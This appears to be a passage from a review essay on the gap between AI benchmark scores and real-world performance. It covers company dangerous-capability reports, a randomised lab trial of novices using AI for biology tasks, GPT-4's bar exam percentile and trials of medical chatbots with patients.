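Before these changes, the largest factor explained 72% of the variation the tests shared. With both in place, the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns presents the loss of the dominant factor as a benefit of the new model, but the curve seems to account for most of the change, since a version with the curve and without the size term produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The three factors in the full model still rose with size, which makes it hard to treat them as abilities independent of it.

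Kearns then tested whether the factors could predict new results. He left out one set of puzzles at a time, estimated each model's factors from the other 18 sets, and used the lower 80% of scores on the omitted set to predict the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.16 |
| An earlier method that summarises benchmark scores | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

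The thesis's abstract reports higher predictive accuracy than the earlier method, but the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles. Both methods predicted much more accurately than model size alone, so the scores contain information beyond size. A statistical model of this kind could help designers find benchmarks that duplicate one another, but like Zhu's correlations, it cannot show whether any of them predicts results in real use.

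### From scores to safety conclusions in company reports

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish the results of dangerous-capability tests on their own models to show that the models are not too dangerous to release. Their 2025 reports contain many scores but often little argument connecting those scores to that conclusion.

OpenAI, for example, reported its o3 model's results on four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It noted that the first was close to saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, a capability that would have put them in its high-risk category. It did not explain how it had estimated help to novices from these scores, or what result would have put o3 in that category.

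Scores that high neither rule out a dangerous capability nor establish one. OpenAI's conclusion could well have been correct, but it needed evidence other than these four scores, and outsiders could not tell what that evidence was.

Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests and concluded that the model did not yet consistently or completely help people past the hardest stages of making a weapon. It gave no human baseline, so readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model knew less than an expert or thought it was safe despite knowing more. The model's cybersecurity scores were low enough to make DeepMind's conclusion about that area plausible, but the company did not state what score would have changed its conclusion in either area.

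Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons but mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant. In its report on the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company had warned that one set of biology questions was saturated and no longer worked as a rule-out test. It did not repeat the warning in its report on the Claude 4 models, so anyone who read only that report would not have known to discount the result on those questions.

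Anthropic did supply the missing step for one group of hacking exercises. It argued that a model without these skills is unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to be of much help to experts. Low scores can rule out a danger only if the tested skills are necessary for it, and because Anthropic published its argument that they are, security specialists can dispute it. Anthropic could have put the same kind of sentence next to its biology scores with almost no effort.

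Readers also need to know how hard a company tried to get its model to perform well. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had earlier scored Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.51 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Claude 3.6 Sonnet was about ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic responded that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. That may be right, but without an account of the differences, nobody outside the company could tell whether Anthropic had underestimated its models.

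The number of attempts can matter as much. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, and about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Both figures can be accurate, but they measure performance over different numbers of attempts.

Meta treated low scores on its own hacking tests as evidence that a dangerous capability was absent. The Naptime project's far higher scores on one of those tests, CyberSecEval 2, undermined this argument. Meta was still right that the model wasn't a dangerous hacker, but the test could not have revealed the danger if it had been.

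These cases come from a handful of reports and stand out because of their flaws, so unlike a systematic review, they can't show how common such gaps are. The models in them are also more than a year old. But anyone can ask the same two questions about a newer report: what result would have changed the company's mind, and why would that result have mattered?

### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as a critic who considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and who wants to understand why they have driven progress anyway. According to the magazine's history of the field, the first speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, a US defence research agency, showed in 1987 that the leading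 AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. The disappointment contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012, by contrast, results on ImageNet persuaded researchers that neural networks were worth reconsidering.

Hardt (2025) sets out the usual objections to benchmarks. Researchers who compete on a fixed test may tune their models to its quirks, and the resulting scores are especially misleading in comparisons between machines and people. He defends benchmarks as much better at ranking models than at measuring them. The strongest evidence is an experiment in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web material that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main image-recognition designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same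 order as they had on ImageNet.

This is a good defence of using benchmarks to choose between methods. It supports claims that depend on the absolute score less well, because that score does not carry over, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test.

People who use benchmarks at work seem to have reached a similar view. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports that a low score can stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score does not guarantee deployment. Practitioners who work on products or policy often found public benchmarks insufficient and built their own tests or looked for other evidence. The paper contrasts this with research, where a benchmark can make a field grow just by existing.

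Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress. Its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by Greg Burnham, argues that a good benchmark helps to answer a broader question than whether AI can do one specific task. For example, Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index, and if the index suddenly rose faster, that would be a sign that progress had accelerated, even if nobody knew exactly what a one-point gain meant in practice. Burnham acknowledges that uncertainty, since scores may rise together because models have some underlying general ability, or only because companies buy training data for every field at once.

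Benchmarks can also give early warning. In July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Burnham writes that cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably "ringing alarm bells" before the incident. If so, the scores gave a useful warning, although they could not have predicted that particular event.

Some benchmarks stay informative for longer than critics expect. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says that GPQA appeared at the end of 2023 and was not really saturated until the winter of 2025, even though models that reason before answering arrived in the meantime. The speaker credits the effort of paying experts to write the questions and try one another's, which confirmed that the chemistry questions, for example, were hard even for physicists.

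Benchmarks can only partly answer several of Burnham's questions. Whether AI can speed up AI research depends largely on work inside a few secretive companies, and a realistic test would need a lot of expensive computing. If a model can improve through practice after its release, earlier tests cannot establish the limit of what it will be able to do. Epoch looks for this ability by having models play a long, complicated board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, the models had shown little or no improvement.

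Most readers want to know whether AI can do their job, but Burnham notes that most benchmarks still test narrow tasks such as fixing a bug or writing a report. His favourite attempt at a broader test is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. The agent has to deal with whatever happens in a working business, including things no test designer thought of. Burnham expects many more such tests, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of traditional benchmarks.

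## Biology: test scores compared with a laboratory trial

Biology allows an unusually direct comparison between proxy scores and real work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That summer, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory and let half of them use o3 and other leading AI models. The beginners with AI completed the main tasks no more often than those without it.

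People fear that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The test and the trial are both proxies for that risk, though the trial is the closer one.

### The tests

The WMDP benchmark has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In an assessment for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that WMDP's questions often read like a science quiz. They suggest this is because the benchmark's designers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, which doesn't require questions that resemble laboratory work.

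LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers ordinary biological research. In one part, the question writers planted errors in published protocols, and the model has to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that this task measures danger well, since an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. Its questions are about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, often with an image, and the writers tried to choose problems whose answers aren't on the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used a format in which each question lists four to ten statements and the test-taker must identify all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement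 one right one time in 1,024. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

The 94% figure is the share of experts that o3 outscored, not o3's own score. The average expert gets fewer than a quarter of the questions right, so a model can outscore nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong. Even the best models still do: in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about the same on a new version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its success. The score reflects what the model can answer, not what a member of the public could get from it, because SecureBio tested a pre-release version without OpenAI's usual biology filters and left out any questions the model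 refused.

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real danger than the other two benchmarks, because its questions cover practical problems that come up in work with viruses. They think a low score on any of these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous. By mid-2025, WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated and no longer gave that reassurance. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, also found that many biology tasks no longer provide information about leading models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers expect to matter most for real-world risk.

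All of these tests omit two large parts of the real activity: physical skill, such as a steady hand and an eye for healthy cells, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill. A developer can reasonably take precautions without proof that a model is dangerous, and Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, when the company said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

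Some companies also ask people to plan a biological attack on paper, with and without AI, and score the plans. These results can be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%. Ho and Berg point out that the company's threshold, five times that baseline, would be 125%. The scoring scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish its range.

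### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the Active Site trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

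Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other group. In exit surveys, four people in that group admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

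The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task, but they had no teacher and had to find their own instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a safer stand-in that cannot replicate on its own. The other two tasks were micropipetting, as a warm-up, and RNA quantification. The table combines Hong and colleagues' main result with the success rates on single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

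| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group's success rate on all three core tasks was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

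The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The result is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but a headline saying that AI doesn't help beginners in the laboratory would be more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

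The results on single tasks look better for AI. The largest difference was in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 62.5%), but this comparison is less reliable because it excludes everyone who dropped out, and the dropouts in the two groups may differ.

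If success on each of the three core tasks were independent, the single-task success rates imply that about 2% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, so the successes were concentrated in the same few people, partly because participants had to pass cell culture before they could try virus production. The main result therefore depends heavily on which group happened to get a few unusually capable beginners.

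Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that treats the five tasks as related and allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core tasks together, the raw result favored the group without AI, but the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.32 because it also uses data from the tasks on which AI users did better. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

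They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, more of the AI group had completed the step. These results amount to far fewer than 21 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead carries over into the later steps. The results still suggest that AI helped people get started and get further, which could matter for someone with more than eight weeks.

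Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less confident that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### The same generation of models on a computer

Zhang and colleagues also compared beginners with and without AI, but on problems that need only a computer. They used eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, and gave people up to 13 hours for the longest. Many of the models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were also used in the laboratory trial. This time the beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

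The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so people with AI still got most answers wrong. That is about a 3.4-fold increase, so a reader who takes the published multiplier to mean "four times as many right answers" will slightly overestimate the effect. The multiplier probably comes from a statistical model or a ratio of odds. Even so, an increase of 12 percentage points is large, and much larger than anything the laboratory trial found for the core tasks as a whole.

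On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, beginners with AI outscored the experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet but not AI. The result therefore shows that beginners with AI can outscore experts without it on these questions, but it doesn't show how experts with AI would score.

The study has weaknesses of its own. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, though they worked on them for two months, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. Another 47, all with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the long computing tasks, typically one each. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. A few people also found some of the questions posted online.

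The AI models often did better alone than beginners did with their help, even when the whole task was to answer a question on a screen. The beginners may have asked the models poor questions or overruled correct advice. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a beginner will do with its help, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Earlier computer-based studies found less uplift. An OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4 found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant, and an exercise by the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Those studies used older models and different tasks, so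 the change can't be attributed to better models alone.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Comparing them with the results directly measures the gap between what informed people thought AI could do and what happened.

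| | Median forecast, AI group | Median forecast, internet group |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The median forecast for the AI group's success rate was about five times too high. The virologists' median was nearly eight times too high, but much of their error had nothing to do with AI. They overestimated the beginners most, expecting 30% to succeed with the internet alone. Their medians for the two groups imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the Bayesian estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks, so they perhaps overestimated the AI least. The superforecasters came closest on both success rates but expected AI to double the rate.

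That comparison is rough, since a ratio of two medians isn't the same as the typical ratio that individual forecasters had in mind, and there were only 17 virologists. But it shows why a forecast for the AI group alone is a poor measure of how far someone overrates AI. The survey respondents also knew the subject well. Members of the public who have only seen "beats 94% of virologists" in a headline were not surveyed and might be further off.

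After learning the result, the forecasters only slightly changed their estimates of the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a sensible response to a small trial of beginners, because an outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or from skilled people.

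### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the trial's result is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to put into words and that people learn mainly by doing. If so, better AI answers won't help much. Another explanation is that the AI models gave bad answers, in which case newer models might help much more.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, supports the second explanation. The researchers looked at molecular cloning, which begins with planning that can be done entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 participants then succeeded, so it looked as if most had failed because they lacked laboratory skills.

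The reanalysis found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. According to the participants' notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method, which left 29 people with a workable plan. The 12 successes are 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the practical work may have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared.

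Rodriguez and colleagues recognise that the 41% is an upper estimate, because people who planned badly might also have failed at the practical work. The counts also cover only the AI group. They help to explain why people with AI failed, but the same counts for the internet group would be needed to explain why the AI group did no better. SecureBio has some stake in the question, since it built the VCT and a mismatch caused by poor laboratory skills would count against tests of that kind. But the central finding doesn't depend much on anyone's judgement, because the notebooks record what people used.

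Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on cloning. They had chosen the models partly for their scores on benchmarks that included cloning scenarios, so scoring well on a test of the right subject didn't guarantee good advice on the actual task. One likely reason is that experts write benchmark questions using the right terms and include all the necessary information, whereas a beginner may unknowingly leave out something essential and may not recognise a wrong answer.

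Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and handle poorly written questions much better. Both improvements should especially help beginners. But these findings are about the quality of the advice, and only a new trial can show how many more people would succeed with it.

SecureBio also disputes how hard laboratory skills are to learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They cite the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. These students presumably have teachers and teammates, so they are weak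 evidence about someone working alone.

The laboratory trial's results partly support both sides. In eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI, 55% of beginners succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But in the same group, only 18% managed molecular cloning and 12% virus production. The cloning result now looks partly like a failure of planning.

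### What the trial leaves open

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discusses its limits in an essay for METR (2026). A trial's results depend on both what a model can do and how well people use it. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. People might get better results with more skill, or with tools that other companies build around the models.

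This is plausible, but the trial offers little support for thinking that heavier use would have been enough. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and neither were people who uploaded more images. Success may depend instead on how well people ask, which is harder to measure.

Righetti also stresses that the trial covers a single threat, a beginner trying to do laboratory work. It doesn't test whether AI could help a team of experts design something new. Testing that would be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before.

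The trial is a proxy even for an attack by beginners. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and let people work on them separately. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, do the full tasks and combine the steps, so the trial's success rates may overstate what an attacker could do. They may also understate it, because an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might be more determined than a paid volunteer. Neither point is much use for judging uplift, since AI might help more or less with the parts that the trial left out.

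Time is a bigger obstacle to repeating the trial than cost. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But four people worked on it for more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide, and running benchmarks on each new model in between. He adds that this works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

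Later human studies have not yet settled whether newer models help more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners planned a dangerous laboratory project on paper. Reflection compared its Beam model with an existing model, Kimi K3, to estimate how much risk releasing Beam would add. The company says the result is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Its laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

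Test designers are also trying to make the proxies more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in scientific papers can hide the ambiguity of real results. The benchmark tests the interpretation of experiments, which is a substantial part of laboratory work, but not the physical work.

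Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the Active Site trial would find. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. The forecasters answered before the reanalysis showed how many people had been working from a bad plan.

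## Medicine and law: exam scores compared with practice

A professional exam is a proxy task even for human candidates. The US bar exam, which law graduates normally must pass before they can practise, doesn't test whether someone can calm an angry client or notice that a contract is missing a page. Employers can still infer something about such skills from a pass, because the candidate has usually spent years in law school and a lifetime dealing with people.

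An AI model has trained on a huge amount of text, so it effectively takes a closed-book exam with the books open, as Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. People who know enough to pass usually have other skills that come with that knowledge. Showing that a model has them too requires separate evidence, but readers who judge what is hard for AI by what is hard for people may not realize this.

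In medicine, exam results and clinical skill can differ widely. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes models' scores on medical licensing exams as near-perfect. But in *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric appointments, medical trainees outscored the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on objective measures of clinical competence. The best models matched or beat experienced clinicians on expressed empathy, however, so a patient might not have noticed the gap in competence.

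### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The legal press repeated the figure in headlines such as the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

The Uniform Bar Exam has 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and other written tasks. GPT-4 scored 298 (158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing), well above the most common pass mark of 270. But a percentile also depends on who else took the exam, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. OpenAI gave no source for the percentile it reported. In a footnote to a draft paper, the researchers who ran the simulated exam said they had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting.

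Martínez found that GPT-4's score is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than July candidates. He therefore compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
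| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The percentile drops in the last row because that row counts only people who passed. Of 100 first-time candidates, about 62 score below GPT-4, but 31 of those 62 fail the exam. GPT-4 therefore outscores 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but his conversion table assigns that percentile to a score of 300.) The last two rows are estimates because he had to assume that scores follow a bell curve.

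The right comparison depends on the claim. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, and showing that requires no percentile. A claim that it beats most lawyers requires comparing it with people who passed, and among them it scored slightly below the middle. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who produced the original figure reject Martínez's conclusion. OpenAI's claim was roughly accurate for the February candidates, but few readers would have guessed that most of those candidates had already failed once.

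Martínez points out in Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, that GPT-4 did worst on the bar exam's essays, which he argues are closer than multiple-choice questions to what lawyers do every day. The essay score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score, because the graders departed from the official marking procedure. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original test.

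That score also depended on how GPT-4 was prompted. It got 70.9% of the questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. That increase would move it from the 70th percentile of July candidates to the 95th. Changing the prompt could therefore shift GPT-4's multiple-choice percentile about as much as switching the comparison group from February to July candidates shifted its overall percentile.

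The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already raised a more basic objection in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 post on their blog AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. They argued that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little on practical skills, which are hard to test in a standard format.

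Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that GPT-4 had memorised some test material. Its training data ended in September 2021. On a website for programming contests, it regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September that year but none published after 12 September. Memorisation was probably less of a problem for the bar exam, because outside collaborators seem to have tested GPT-4 on a new one. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to new questions. Any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work, so training on old questions can raise a model's score more than it improves the model's usefulness in a law office.

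This objection makes the exam weak evidence of legal ability, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended finding out by studying professionals who use AI tools at work.

### How a benchmark's name becomes a claim

The bar exam's name helped the claim spread, because people already associate passing the bar with becoming a lawyer. Benchmarks designed for AI can have the same effect if their designers name them after broad abilities. In 2024 the journal Nature ran a headline that AI now beats humans at "basic tasks". The article covered Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data about the field, in which AI systems matched or passed human scores on benchmarks with labels such as "reading comprehension" and "image classification".

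Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, objected to the headline *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* in an essay of the same name. She argues that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability isn't the same as beating them at that ability. She calls such a name a "wishful mnemonic" because it describes what the designers hope their questions test. A journalist who copies the name from a chart label presents that hope as a finding, even if every number on the chart is correct.

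Mitchell gives four reasons why a model's exam score may not show how well it would perform in practice. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or the data may have included so many similar questions that the model can answer by matching patterns, without more general reasoning. The model may also rely on a shortcut. For example, one system that successfully identified skin cancers in photographs used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Finally, a score that correlates with real-world performance in people may not do so in machines.

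Her argument is compatible with rapid progress, which she calls astounding. It does not establish how large the gap between a score and performance in real use is in any particular case. A team at Oxford measured that gap for medical advice.

### The Oxford trial

The trial's question was based on how people already use chatbots. A 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used one for health information in the past year. These people need a chatbot that can help them decide whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance, rather than one that can pass a medical exam.

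Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran the trial with colleagues at Oxford and a group of doctors. Nature Medicine published it in February 2026. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), the team wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed. They first gave the scenarios directly to the models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used one of the models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

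| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure, even though the models scored highly on their own.

With a person between the scenario and the model, scores were about 60 percentage points lower for naming the condition but only about 12 points lower for choosing what to do. The second drop was smaller mostly because the models did poorly on that task by themselves. Even with a complete, well-written description, they chose the wrong course of action more than four times in ten. Naming the condition, where the models scored highest, matters less to a patient than choosing what to do, because a patient can get to hospital in time without knowing the name of the illness.

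The researchers examined about 30 of the conversations in detail. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, about half of the mistakes appeared to occur because users left out important symptoms. One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

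In another case, two people given the same scenario, the bleed on the brain, got very different advice from GPT-4o, which Bean attributed to very small differences in wording. One wrote of a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark room. The other described the same symptoms but said it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care.

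One of those words was "suddenly", so the first user had left out a fact a doctor would want to know. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are warning signs on their own, and the model could have asked how the headache began. Exam questions, like the biology benchmarks, supply such facts in advance.

The trial used invented scenarios, and people may describe their own pain differently from pain they have read about. They might give more detail because they can feel it, or leave things out because they are frightened. The trial also cannot show how people would do with models released since. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the model in the trial, and that its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That figure comes from the company's own data, but it is relevant because follow-up questions can draw out details that people leave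 out.

### Newer models and real patients

Google has since run three studies with people who had real symptoms or real appointments. All three used newer models than the Oxford trial, but none had a group of patients without a chatbot. They can show which kinds of chatbot work better, but not whether patients now do better with a chatbot than with a search engine.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy that the Oxford conversations suggest. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. In one version the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four drew out more information, mostly by asking questions, and were on average about 28% more accurate. The two versions that asked the standard medical history questions included the right diagnosis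 among their top five suggestions 78% of the time.

Comparing that 78% with the Oxford trial's 34.5% does not show that most of the gap has closed, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, while the Oxford team scored what people concluded. A user can read a list with the right answer in third place and believe the first answer. Only about 9% of the users reported a diagnosis from a health professional to check the list against. Some of them already had that diagnosis when they began to chat, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms.

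The paper also concludes that the chatbot's "end-to-end real-world performance is superior to board certified clinicians". The doctors in the comparison only read transcripts of the chatbot's conversations. The result is good evidence that the chatbot interprets a transcript better than they do. In an end-to-end comparison, the doctors would have interviewed patients themselves, as the paper's limitations section largely concedes.

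*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary medical practice. At a Boston clinic, patients talked to AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations, up to five days before an urgent appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%) and included it in its list of possible diagnoses for 88 (90%). Reviewers who didn't know which was which found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and those of the patients' own doctors, but they rated the doctors' plans for treatment and follow-up as more practical and cost-effective.

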